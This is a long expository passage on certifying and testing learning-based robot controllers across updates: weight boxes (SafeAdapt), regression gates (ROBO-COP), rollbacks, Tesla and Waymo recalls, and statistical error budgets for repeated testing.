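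A box can exclude much of the safe set. If it must be symmetric around the current value, k = 0.5, it can extend only 0.1 each way because the lower safe limit is 0.4. The box then covers 0.4 to 0.6, a seventh of the safe range. An update to k = 0.9 gets cut back to 0.6, even though 0.9 is safe.

Extra layers make the problem worse. Suppose the cart's command is u = −abx, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, as in a two-layer network. Only the product ab matters, and it must stay between 0.4 and 1.8. If both weights can fall by r, the box of allowed weights is safe only if (1 − r)(0.5 − r) is at least 0.4, so r can be at most about 0.07. The weights a = 2 and b = 0.25 give the same controller but lie far outside the box.

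### Bounding every network in the box

To prove a box safe, engineers need bounds on the output of every network in it. Interval bound propagation computes these bounds by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. At each layer, it multiplies the range of each signal by the range of each weight and adds the results. For the cart at x = 1, a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for k gives a command between −0.6 and −0.4, so 1.1x + u is between 0.5 and 0.7, which just meets the specification. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method only has to apply it to the two ends of a range. The whole calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once, according to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025).

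The bounds are always valid, but they can be loose, like the simple bounds in branch and bound, because the method ignores connections between signals. The errors build up from layer to layer.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues find a large box by training its limits. Their program alternates between widening the box and adjusting a penalty for breaking the specification. It then checks the finished box separately, because the search can make the box too large.

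The largest box isn't always the most useful. In experiments, the search tended to give plenty of room to weights that hardly affected the output and almost none to the weights the next task needed. The boxes that worked best on the next task appeared early in the search, so the program saves several along the way and picks one later. Using a small sample of the next task's data to choose which weights to leave free also helps. In a test with handwritten digits, this raised average accuracy on the new task from 20% with an ordinary box to as much as 73%.

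### How SafeAdapt builds and uses its box

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, brought this method to reinforcement learning. Their main test is Frozen Lake, a simple grid world in which an agent moves up, down, left or right and has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The old and new tasks have holes in different places. SafeAdapt works in four steps:

1. Engineers write a rule that labels an action in a given state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading straight into a hole in the old task.
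2. A program lists the critical states, those with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions in each.
3. The program enlarges a box around the current weights. Throughout the box, interval bounds must keep the total probability of safe actions above M/(1 + M) in every critical state, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state.
4. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that after every step the program clips each weight back to its limits.

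The threshold in step 3 guarantees that the controller's top choice is safe. Suppose three of the four actions in a state are safe, so the threshold is 3/4. If the safe actions have a total probability above 3/4, at least one of them has more than 1/4. The unsafe action has less than 1/4, so it can't be the most probable. The same argument works for any number of safe actions, and a lower threshold would be enough for a state with fewer than M safe actions.

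Raising the total probability of safe actions doesn't guarantee that the controller will choose one. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions, at 0.45 and 0.15, and an unsafe one at 0.40. The top choice is safe. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action now ranks first. The threshold for the safe total here is 2/3, which excludes both controllers even though the first was safe, so the box is smaller than it needs to be.

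The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, so the program can list every critical state.
- Every critical state has at least one safe action.
- The starting controller already passes the threshold in all of them.
- In use, the robot always takes the most probable action.

The third assumption can take extra work to satisfy, because a controller trained for reward may never have visited some of the critical states. Anisimov and colleagues therefore trained the controller further on the labelled safe actions before computing the box.

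### Results on Frozen Lake

The controller was a network with two layers of 64 neurons. Anisimov and colleagues trained it on the old task, adapted it to the new one by three methods, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. On the 4×4 grid, the averages after adaptation were:

| Method | Critical states still safe | Safe trajectories, old task | Success, old task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
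| Plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Each trajectory figure comes from one episode per seed, so 10% means one controller in ten avoided the holes. The difference between plain fine-tuning and SafeAdapt is too large to be chance, but the 60% for EWC is a rough estimate. SafeAdapt's 100% doesn't depend on the number of episodes, because the proof covers every critical state.

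The controller was safe in 88% of critical states but almost always fell into a hole. The average counts each state once, but an agent that always takes its top choice tends to follow the same route, and if one bad state lies on that route, every run ends there. The 88% figure was the same for every seed and matches one bad state in eight. Training on the new task probably taught the agent a route that runs into one of the old holes.

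The same effect can hide a loss of safety. In Poisoned Apple, a 5×5 grid where the agent collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones, plain fine-tuning and EWC each left 93% of critical states safe. All their trajectories on the old task were still safe, because the agent's usual path did not pass through the unsafe states. Testers who watched only complete runs would have seen nothing wrong, though a different starting point might have exposed the fault.

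The box protects only safety. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with plain fine-tuning. The box also may not contain a controller that can do the new task.

To test scaling, Anisimov and colleagues used another series of Frozen Lake layouts, with 4×4, 6×6 and 8×8 grids and the same network. Plain fine-tuning kept only about half of the critical states safe and none of the trajectories. EWC kept between 67% and 79% of critical states safe, but at most 30% of trajectories. SafeAdapt kept 100% of both at every size. It succeeded on the new task 100% of the time on the two smaller grids and 88% on the largest, where the other methods still reached 100%. (Ten single-episode runs can't average 88%, but seven successes in eight runs round to it, so two runs may be missing.) The drop is small, though even the largest grid has only 64 squares.

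### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only the old task, so keeping the weights inside the box doesn't keep the agent out of the new holes while it learns where they are. On Frozen Lake, the input also includes a label for the current task, which makes it easier for the agent to behave differently in each. A warehouse robot may get no such label, although SafeAdapt also kept every critical state safe in Poisoned Apple, which has none.

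The assumption that the robot always takes its top choice matters for robots that learn while they work. PPO, the training algorithm used here, picks actions at random according to their probabilities. An unsafe action with a probability of 0.2 is never the top choice in a controller that passes the threshold, but the agent would take it about one time in five during exploration. Every intermediate version is therefore safe to deploy on the old task only if the robot stops exploring there.

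Momentum can break the second assumption, because an arm moving too fast to stop before it reaches a person has no safe action left. Engineers would have to label such states unsafe, much as a barrier certificate does, so that the rule forbids the earlier action that led there. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions during operation, to cover dangers several steps ahead.

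In deep networks, the loose bounds become the main obstacle. A small range in an early layer grows as it passes through later ones, so the search leaves early layers almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that these layers can end up effectively frozen. For ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers, they certified and retrained only the final classifier. With large language models, they kept the model fixed and certified a single layer that sorted its outputs into categories such as hateful and harmless. A maker could try certifying a small correction trained on top of a frozen VLA, like the one in RLT, but AgiBot's fleet learning changed far more of the network.

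Their guarantee is also weaker than SafeAdapt's, because it concerns average accuracy on the old task. The proof uses a finite sample, so it needs an allowance for sampling error, which is about 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 held-out examples and 99% confidence. An average can also stay high while the network fails on every example of a rare hazard. SafeAdapt avoids this by using the worst critical state, but it needs a complete list of those states, which for a robot with cameras would have to include every image in which some action is dangerous.

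### Boxes that shrink with each task

If a controller has to stay safe on several old tasks, its weights must lie inside the box for each of them. The permitted region is the overlap of these boxes, so it can only shrink as tasks are added.

The cart example shows how quickly the boxes can restrict later training. The first box allows k from 0.4 to 0.6, so training can raise k to 0.6 at most. Suppose the next task involves the heavier load described earlier, which requires k between 0.55 and 1.95. A symmetric box around 0.6 for that load runs from 0.55 to 0.65 and overlaps the first box only from 0.55 to 0.6. Every value from 0.55 to 1.8 would be safe with both loads, but the boxes allow only a small part of that range. If the new load had required k above 0.6, training could not have reached a safe value.

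Engineers can recover some room for training by recomputing the old task's box around the current weights. With k at 0.6, a new box for the original load runs from 0.4 to 0.8, and repeating this would eventually make the whole safe range available. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do something similar when they can keep samples from old tasks. If training inside the overlap doesn't reach a target accuracy, their program computes a new region from the stored samples and continues. This requires another proof, but a fairly quick one. In a timing test with two digit-recognition tasks, computing the box took about 13 seconds out of 43, while ordinary training took 16 seconds in total. SafeAdapt has so far been tested only on a single change of task.

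### Continuous motion

A real robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can list its critical states one by one. It could instead divide them into cells and use ranges for the state as well as the weights, but this shrinks the box of weights it can certify. For the cart's cell from x = 0.9 to x = 1, interval arithmetic combines the largest drift, 1.1 × 1, with the weakest correction, 0.9k. To keep the result at or below 0.7, k must be at least 0.444, so the box around 0.5 extends less than 0.06 each way instead of 0.1. Smaller cells allow a larger box, but there are more of them to check.

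Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues had already certified weight boxes for continuous motion with a more exact method in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). They looked for an invariant set, a set of states that the robot can't leave under any controller in the box. It plays the same role as the region where a barrier certificate is zero or negative. They represented the set with a second neural network and trained it on a solver's counterexamples, as is done for neural certificates. Here, though, the solver searches over the weights in the box as well as the robot's states.

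The controllers were Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights at random from a probability distribution. The proof therefore allows the weights to change at every step, as long as they stay inside the box. This is useful for fleet learning, because the guarantee would still hold if new weights arrived mid-movement. Switching between two controllers that are each safe on their own may not be safe, since one could leave the robot in a state that the other can't handle.

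Lechner and colleagues tested three simulated systems: an unstable linear system, a pendulum and a vehicle avoiding an intruder. When all the weights could vary, the largest boxes they verified reached 0.5 standard deviations each way for the linear system and 1.5 for the other two. The proofs took 96 to 877 seconds. They also proposed clipping the weights back into the box after each training step, but did not test this in their experiments. The method needs a known model of the robot's motion, and the systems tested had at most three state variables each.

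Control engineers have another way to keep learning inside a safe set, which is to design the controller so that no choice of weights can leave it. For the cart, training could adjust a free number v and set

> k = 0.4 + 1.4/(1 + e^(−v))

Whatever v is, k stays between 0.4 and 1.8, so the program never has to clip anything and no part of the safe range is lost. *React to Surprises* (2025) does the same for neural controllers with memory, so every weight vector gives a stabilising controller. Other methods clip the weights by projecting them onto a set that guarantees stability. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) does this after each training step for linear systems, and *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) also requires a margin for errors in the model. These methods handle continuous commands directly, but a stable robot isn't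 necessarily safe, as the cart with k = 0.35 showed.

Without formulas for the safe set, engineers can estimate it locally from trial runs. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) start with a simple controller known to be safe and add a neural network whose output is initially zero. Before each update, their method, SCPO, uses recent trials to estimate how changing the weights would affect safety scores. It adds an allowance that grows with the square of the change, then picks the update closest to the proposed one that should keep every score within its limit. If a trial of the new weights fails, SCPO increases the allowance and tries again. In a simulation of an object pushed along a line, it rejected harmful updates from a malicious teacher. But the guarantee depends on estimated constants and a chosen set of test scenarios,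 and the method needs new trials for every update.

### Limiting changes in behaviour

Engineers can also limit how much the controller's behaviour changes and leave the weights alone. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, first estimate the chance ε that a base controller breaks its specification during a run. The new controller may then make any action at most α times as likely as the base controller does. Over T steps, any unsafe run becomes at most α^T times as likely, so

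> chance of a violation under the new controller ≤ ε · α^T

This bound requires no model of the robot or list of dangerous states. It holds for a network of any size, provided the starting conditions and the robot's physics stay the same. A calculation that takes milliseconds enforces the limit by adjusting the controller's action probabilities at every step.

The exponent causes the difficulty, as it did when reweighting old trials. Cloete and colleagues simulated a small robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps and avoid a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base controller bounded its chance of failure at 0.9%. The formula raises that limit to about 10% at α = 1.12 and to 100% at about 1.25, where it is uninformative. Tests of the new controllers gave bounds of about 2.5% over the same range, so the formula's limit was far too high. The permitted change was also small, and at α = 1.12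 it shortened successful runs by only 2.1%.

To keep T low, the researchers had already made the robot decide a tenth as often. Over a run of 1,000 steps, α could be no more than about 1.0023 if the bound is to rise at most tenfold, and few useful updates would fit within that limit.

### Learning the robot's physics at the same time

The size of a certified region also depends on how well engineers know the robot. Suppose the cart's true factor is 1.1, but they know only that it is between 1.0 and 1.2. The controller must then be safe for every factor in that range, which reduces the safe range for k to between 0.5 and 1.7. If measurements narrow the factor to between 1.08 and 1.12, the safe range for k grows to between 0.42 and 1.78.

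Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) built a learning method on this idea in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, predicts the robot's next state with a margin of error that is smaller where there are more measurements. Their program uses the worst case within that margin to check, on a grid of states, that a Lyapunov function falls at every step. The largest region where the check succeeds is safe for the current controller. The robot collects new data only inside this region, and the program uses the data to improve the model and update the controller.

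The certified region here consists of states, not weights, so the program must recompute it for every new controller. Unlike SafeAdapt, the method can't approve updates in advance, but it can show that more of the robot's range is safe than engineers first knew.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using a controller with two layers of 32 neurons. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen. To learn faster, they used narrower margins of error than their theory requires, which weakens the guarantee. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables. Updates don't have to happen in real time, though, because the robot can keep using its current controller during the check. If an update makes the safe region smaller, the program can go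 back to the previous controller.

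## Testing each update before release, and withdrawing it afterwards

Nobody can yet prove a whole VLA safe or certify a useful region of its weights, so makers of large controllers rely on testing. The usual practice comes from ordinary software engineering. Engineers compare the updated controller, the candidate, with the one in service, the incumbent. They release a good candidate to a few robots and then to the rest, and they watch for faults so that they can withdraw it. A careful maker might use these stages:

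| Stage | What the candidate does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation suite | Attempts a fixed set of simulated tasks | It fails cases that the incumbent passes |
| Shadow running | Receives a working robot's sensor data, but the robot ignores its commands | Its commands are late, wild or dangerous |
| Supervised trial | Does real tasks | It does worse than the incumbent by more than a set tolerance |
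| Partial release | Controls a small part of the fleet | Its robots have more faults than those still running the incumbent |
| Full release | Controls every robot | Monitoring, users or authorities find a fault |

A regression gate is a test that an update must pass before release. A regression is any behaviour that the update has made worse. Some systems have no gate. For example, AgiBot's learner sent each new set of weights to all 16 robots without testing it.

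### Simulated tests and shadow running

Simulation is the cheapest stage. Engineers can start both versions from exactly the same positions, so luck affects the comparison less. They can also recreate any failure that happens in service as a test that later updates must pass.

The choice of test cases can matter more than their number. Random disturbances would hardly ever reveal the fault in the updated cart from the running example (k = 0.35). A simulated slope would reveal it quickly, but the testers have to think to include one. A test suite that resembles the training data can likewise miss failures like Pi0's under altered lighting or camera positions.

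In shadow running, the updated controller computes commands from a working robot's sensor data, but only the current controller's commands move the robot. This exposes the update to real conditions without physical risk, and quickly shows if it runs too slowly on the robot's computer. But because the sensor data come from movements the current controller produced, the test doesn't show how the updated controller would respond to the results of its own commands.

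Suppose the cart runs with k = 0.5 while the candidate, with k = 0.35, runs in shadow mode. The incumbent keeps the cart within 0.75, where the two commands differ by only 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.11. Engineers could also use a model of the cart to predict where each shadow command would take it. From 0.75, with the worst disturbance, the next position would be 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.3, or about 0.86, which is still within the limit of 1. The unsafe candidate would therefore pass this check on every command, however long the shadow run lasted.

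Differences between the commands of vision-language-action models (VLAs) are also hard to interpret. Two good controllers may pick up the same cup from different sides, so a large difference between their commands may not indicate a fault in either.

### How ROBO-COP tests a candidate

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University and NVIDIA, gives a detailed example of a gate for VLAs. It describes ROBO-COP, a system for robot arms that retrains its VLA while it works. For each attempt at a task, a general-purpose AI model, called the planner, writes a short program that can call scripted movements or the VLA π0.5. After each attempt, the system adds what worked and what failed to a written memory, which the planner reads the next time.

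The system also turns its own attempts into training data. It cuts each recording into segments that each show one skill, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and keeps those that two AI judges accept, even if the attempt as a whole failed. Another AI model decides when there is enough useful data to train a candidate. Training always starts from the original VLA rather than the incumbent, so a candidate can lack a skill that an earlier update added.

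The candidate then goes on trial for up to 25 attempts at the task. For the skills it trained on, the planner tries the candidate first. If the candidate fails, the planner can fall back on the incumbent or a scripted movement and still finish the job. The gate has two numerical conditions:

> task success during the trial ≥ incumbent's recent success rate − 0.1
>
> completion rate on each earlier skill ≥ incumbent's completion rate on it − 0.1

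The incumbent's recent rate comes from up to 30 attempts before training. "Earlier skills" are those that previously adopted updates trained for. If a candidate meets both conditions, an AI reviewer examines the record of each call to decide whether the candidate really performed its new skills. The reviewer must not count doubtful cases as successes, and the system treats an unreadable answer as a veto. The trial ends in one of three verdicts:

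- **Adopt:** the candidate replaces the incumbent, and its new skills join the list of earlier skills.
- **Revert:** the candidate has failed a condition or the review, and the incumbent stays. This can happen early, after five attempts that used the candidate, if it keeps failing at its main skill.
- **Starved:** fewer than five attempts used the candidate, so there is too little evidence to judge it. The system discards it.

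Without the last verdict, a candidate that the planner hardly used could pass because of the incumbent's work. The fallback causes a milder version of this problem in every trial, because the incumbent can complete a task after the candidate has failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore check individual skills as well as whole tasks.

The skill condition covers less than it seems to, though. Rare skills can't block adoption, because the condition ignores any skill with fewer than five calls during the trial. A call can also count as complete simply because the arm stopped moving. And the list of earlier skills is empty until the first adoption, so the condition doesn't protect anything the original VLA could already do. In the simulated experiments, only one of the 12 candidates followed an earlier adoption on the same task, so there were no earlier skills to check for the other 11.

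### What the gate achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated tasks, such as sorting recycling and moving bananas into a bin. It made 100 attempts at each task while learning, then 50 more from new starting positions with its weights and memory fixed. They compared it with the same system with frozen weights, and with a version that retrained after every 30 attempts and deployed each result without a test. Success rates in the final 50 attempts were:

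| Tasks | Frozen weights | Every update deployed | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA can do alone (3) | 89.3% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Scripted movements can do alone (4) | 55.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Neither can do alone (3) | 53.3% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| All ten | 64.8% | 65.8% | 73.8% |

The gate rejected five of the 12 candidates. It rejected the first candidate on four tasks, and on three of these the version that deployed every update did worse than frozen weights. When putting a misplaced object back, that version succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 92% for frozen weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rejections avoided real regressions. They probably did, but the evidence is indirect because the versions with and without the gate trained at different times and so produced different candidates.

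The version without a gate trained on data that had passed the same two judges, but it gained only one percentage point over frozen weights, so careful data selection is evidently not always enough. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) relies on such selection alone. Its system scores several possible movements before the arm makes one, then trains on the successful runs. This raised performance by an average of 10% in simulation, but the algorithm never compares the retrained controller with the old one. The gate may not be the only source of ROBO-COP's advantage, because ROBO-COP also chose when to train and did not retrain the VLA on three tasks that the system already did well.

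The nine-point lead over frozen weights falls to four points without the block-sorting task, on which ROBO-COP scored 60% and the frozen system 6%. Each system had only one learning run per task, so another run could give quite different figures.

On the three tasks that the VLA could do alone, ROBO-COP did worse overall than the system with frozen weights. On one of them, moving bananas into a bin, it never retrained, and it scored 92% while the frozen system scored 88%. On the other two it adopted an update and scored 72% and 76%, while the frozen system scored 90% on both. The gate seems to have let through two harmful updates, though differences in memory may explain part of the gap. Neither update had any earlier skills to check, the incumbent could rescue failed attempts, and the tolerance allowed a ten-point drop. Also, 25 attempts are enough to detect only large declines.

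The team also tested ROBO-COP on three tasks with real robot arms, in trials of ten attempts. It averaged 50.0% success, compared with 38.3% for frozen weights. All of the gain came from one task, emptying a lidded pot, where successes rose from 7 in 20 to 14 in 20. On another task, the gate rejected the only candidate update, and both systems scored 40%. On the third, ROBO-COP skipped training. When the researchers forced it to train on that task without the gate, success fell from 40% to 20%.

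All these figures measure task success, not harm. An attempt on the real arms succeeded if every object ended up in the right place within 40 to 90 seconds, depending on the task. A candidate that swung the arm faster past somebody's hand could meet both conditions, and might even score higher because of the time limit. A maker could add a condition on speed near people or on contact force, but ROBO-COP's numerical gate has neither. The trial itself is also risky because the candidate is moving a real arm. The incumbent can take over after a missed grasp, but taking over after a collision would not undo any harm done.

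### Going back to an earlier version

A maker can easily reload the old weights if it has kept them, but this doesn't always restore the old behaviour, because other parts of the system may have adapted to the new version.

Suppose, for example, that a candidate VLA in ROBO-COP keeps dropping a red block during its trial, and the system records in its memory that scripted movements work better than the VLA for this block. The gate then rejects the candidate and the incumbent returns. The advice stays, so the planner stops using the VLA for a grasp that the incumbent does well. If the gate adopts a candidate, the memory instead holds advice about the old VLA. If the old VLA was bad at the grasp, the planner may never use the new one for it, even if the new one does it well.

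After every adoption or reversion, ROBO-COP therefore rewrites references to the candidate and marks any advice against using the VLA as unverified for the version now in service. It keeps the advice because the new version may have the same weakness, and later attempts can test the advice again. A starved candidate leaves the memory unchanged.

Memory can make a controller worse even when the weights never change. On the block-sorting task, the frozen system succeeded in 61% of attempts while it was learning, but in 6% afterwards, when it used the memory saved at the end. Its performance was already declining late in the learning period. The VLA was the same throughout, so the memory is the most likely cause. A maker that could restore only the weights could not have reversed the decline, because the weights had not changed.

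The software that converts the VLA's outputs into movements needs the same care. ROBO-COP recalculates the scale of these outputs for each new training set, so a rollback has to restore both the old weights and the old scale.

A maker could avoid such mismatches by saving the weights, scale, memory and planner together and restoring them all at once. The robot would then lose everything it had learned since the save, including useful facts about a customer's home. The maker also has to know which version each robot is running. Waymo could identify every vehicle affected by its recalls because it owns the vehicles and has a record of their software. A maker may have no such record for robots that train their own weights on site.

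### A withdrawal within a day

Releasing an update to part of the fleet limits the harm it can do, but also limits what engineers can learn. If a fleet of 3,000 robots all had the update, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 days of a robot's operation would appear about every three days. If only 1% of the fleet had it, the fault would take 333 days on average to appear. A small first stage therefore catches frequent faults, but rare ones usually appear after the full release.

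On 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2, which it later withdrew. The release included a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, and had a frequent fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, the update could break the connection between two onboard chips when one of them woke from a low-power state. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could calculate negative speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings and sudden braking.

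The fault was in the link between the chips. Neither a comparison of the old and new weights nor a driving simulation that started with both chips awake would have detected it.

Reports of trouble came in on 24 October. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021) describes how Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. As part of its response, Tesla also temporarily switched off two safety functions, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, on affected cars. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a return to the previous test version, 10.2, but Tesla North (2021) reported that owners instead received an ordinary release without the test software.

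Engineers tested a corrected version overnight and could not reproduce the fault, according to the recall filing quoted by Teslarati. They began sending out the update on the morning of 25 October, and switched the safety functions back on in cars that had installed it. Because the engineers knew what triggered the fault, failing to reproduce it was fairly good evidence that they had fixed it, though it was little evidence about whether the corrected version had new faults.

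### Waymo's school-bus fault

Waymo took much longer to find the fault behind its 2025 school-bus recall. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo told NHTSA that, with the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, so the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. A test of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed the problem, because it arose from the combination of the two.

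The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and passed a bus with its stop arm still out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. At the end of the month, a company safety committee approved a fix outside the usual release schedule. Waymo said the fix was validated successfully, but the filing gives no details of the validation. The fix then went out in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

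When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

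Waymo's validation evidently did not establish that its cars would reliably stay stopped for school buses. The number of later incidents doesn't by itself prove that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and there has been much more time for incidents since then.

### When there is no good version to restore

Rolling back an update removes a fault only if the earlier version didn't have it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, covers fifth-generation driving software dating from March 2022 to May 2026. Cars with this software could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed.

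In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

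Waymo began installing a software fix on 16 June. The fix improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, four days before the last car had the fix. The filing describes these changes but no tests of them.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. It then adjusted where its cars could drive, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Three more cars still entered a construction zone on 9 November. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country. The resulting recall covered 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls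 On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo still had no permanent fix by 30 November.

Waymo had filed the freeway recall on 19 November, along with another over a crash on 8 May. In that crash, a Waymo car had stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove on when the junction looked clear and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong explains that the software did not reliably retain the order to stop once the officer was out of sight. A test with an officer in plain view would not have exposed this fault. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September, four months after the crash. Waymo finished the rollout on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

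Waymo's interim remedy for the freeway fault was to keep its cars off freeways. A restriction like this can take effect before engineers understand the cause, and it doesn't require a working older version of the software. A maker of household robots could similarly disable one task, such as carrying hot drinks, while keeping the robot in service for other tasks.

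## What repeated testing can show about a long series of updates

A fault that appears once in several thousand tasks will usually not show up in a trial of 25 attempts. The number of attempts needed depends on how rare a fault the maker wants to rule out and how many updates it plans to release.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, engineers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

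> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tasks without a failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. If one task fails, it needs about 47,000 tasks in total.

At three minutes a task, AgiBot's 16 robots would need almost four days of continuous operation to complete 30,000 tasks, while their whole online training run lasted four hours. The 3/n rule applies to one version of the controller, so the count restarts at zero after every update.

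The tasks must also be independent and typical of real use. If the robots do all 30,000 tasks in 30 kitchens, and the hazard is a feature of the kitchen, such as a glass door, the maker has in effect run 30 trials. The rule then gives a limit of about 10%.

Comparing success rates takes fewer trials, but the comparison is still unreliable when there are very few. Suppose the incumbent succeeds 70% of the time, and a candidate passes if it completes at least 6 of 10 tasks. A candidate with a true success rate of 50% will pass 38% of the time, and one exactly as good as the incumbent will fail 15% of the time. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 60, these figures fall to about 3% and 1%.

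### Small losses that add up

Two equally good controllers rarely get the same score, so a gate has to allow some apparent loss. Statisticians call the largest acceptable loss the non-inferiority margin, and ROBO-COP's ten-point tolerance serves as one. If each version may be half a percentage point worse than the one before, the success rate can fall ten points over twenty updates without a failed test. Testers are also unlikely to notice any single half-point drop. At success rates near 90%, they would need about 45,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

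Drug researchers call this slow decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in diagnostic software that its makers keep retraining. It scores simulated programs on sensitivity, the share of ill patients a program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one score and lowers neither by more than five points.

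In one simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that lost 2.5 points on one score and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which score fell. Each update is acceptable by itself, but any two in a row lower both scores. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

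| What a candidate had to match | Steadily worsening proposals (start: 0.788) | Rising and falling proposals (start: 0.697) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, testing only against the latest version let through about nine bad updates on average, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Testing against a fixed reference, the original version, prevented most of this because the losses could no longer add up. But in the second simulation the original was poor, so later versions could lose about half of what their predecessors had gained and still pass.

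The rule in the last row worked well in both cases. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. However, it took longer to accept large, genuine improvements than a comparison with the latest version did.

A developer of diagnostic software can run every old version on the same stored scans, but a robot has to repeat the tasks for each version tested. A robot maker might therefore keep only two old versions for comparison, the one it originally certified and the best one since. It should test them in the same weeks as the candidate, because otherwise a worn gripper could make the candidate look worse than it is.

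### Sharing out the risk of error

Even a gate with the right reference sometimes passes an unacceptable candidate. Suppose it passes 5% of them. If developers submit 50 unacceptable candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. A fleet that is updated daily receives 50 updates in less than two months. Most developers won't submit 50 unacceptable candidates in a row, but ten are enough for a 40% chance that one gets through.

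The usual remedy is an error budget. The maker sets a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of ever accepting a bad update, and gives each test a share of it. If 50 tests are planned and the shares are equal, each test gets 0.1%. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the limit holds even if the tests are related.

A robot that keeps learning has no fixed number of tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe error budgets for a system that goes on modifying itself indefinitely. (A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help.) In one of their schedules, test number k gets

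> share of test k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

where δ is the whole budget. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. However many tests there are, the shares never add up to more than δ.

The guarantee holds only if engineers freeze each candidate before collecting its test data, count failed and interrupted tests against the budget, and prevent updates from altering the gate.

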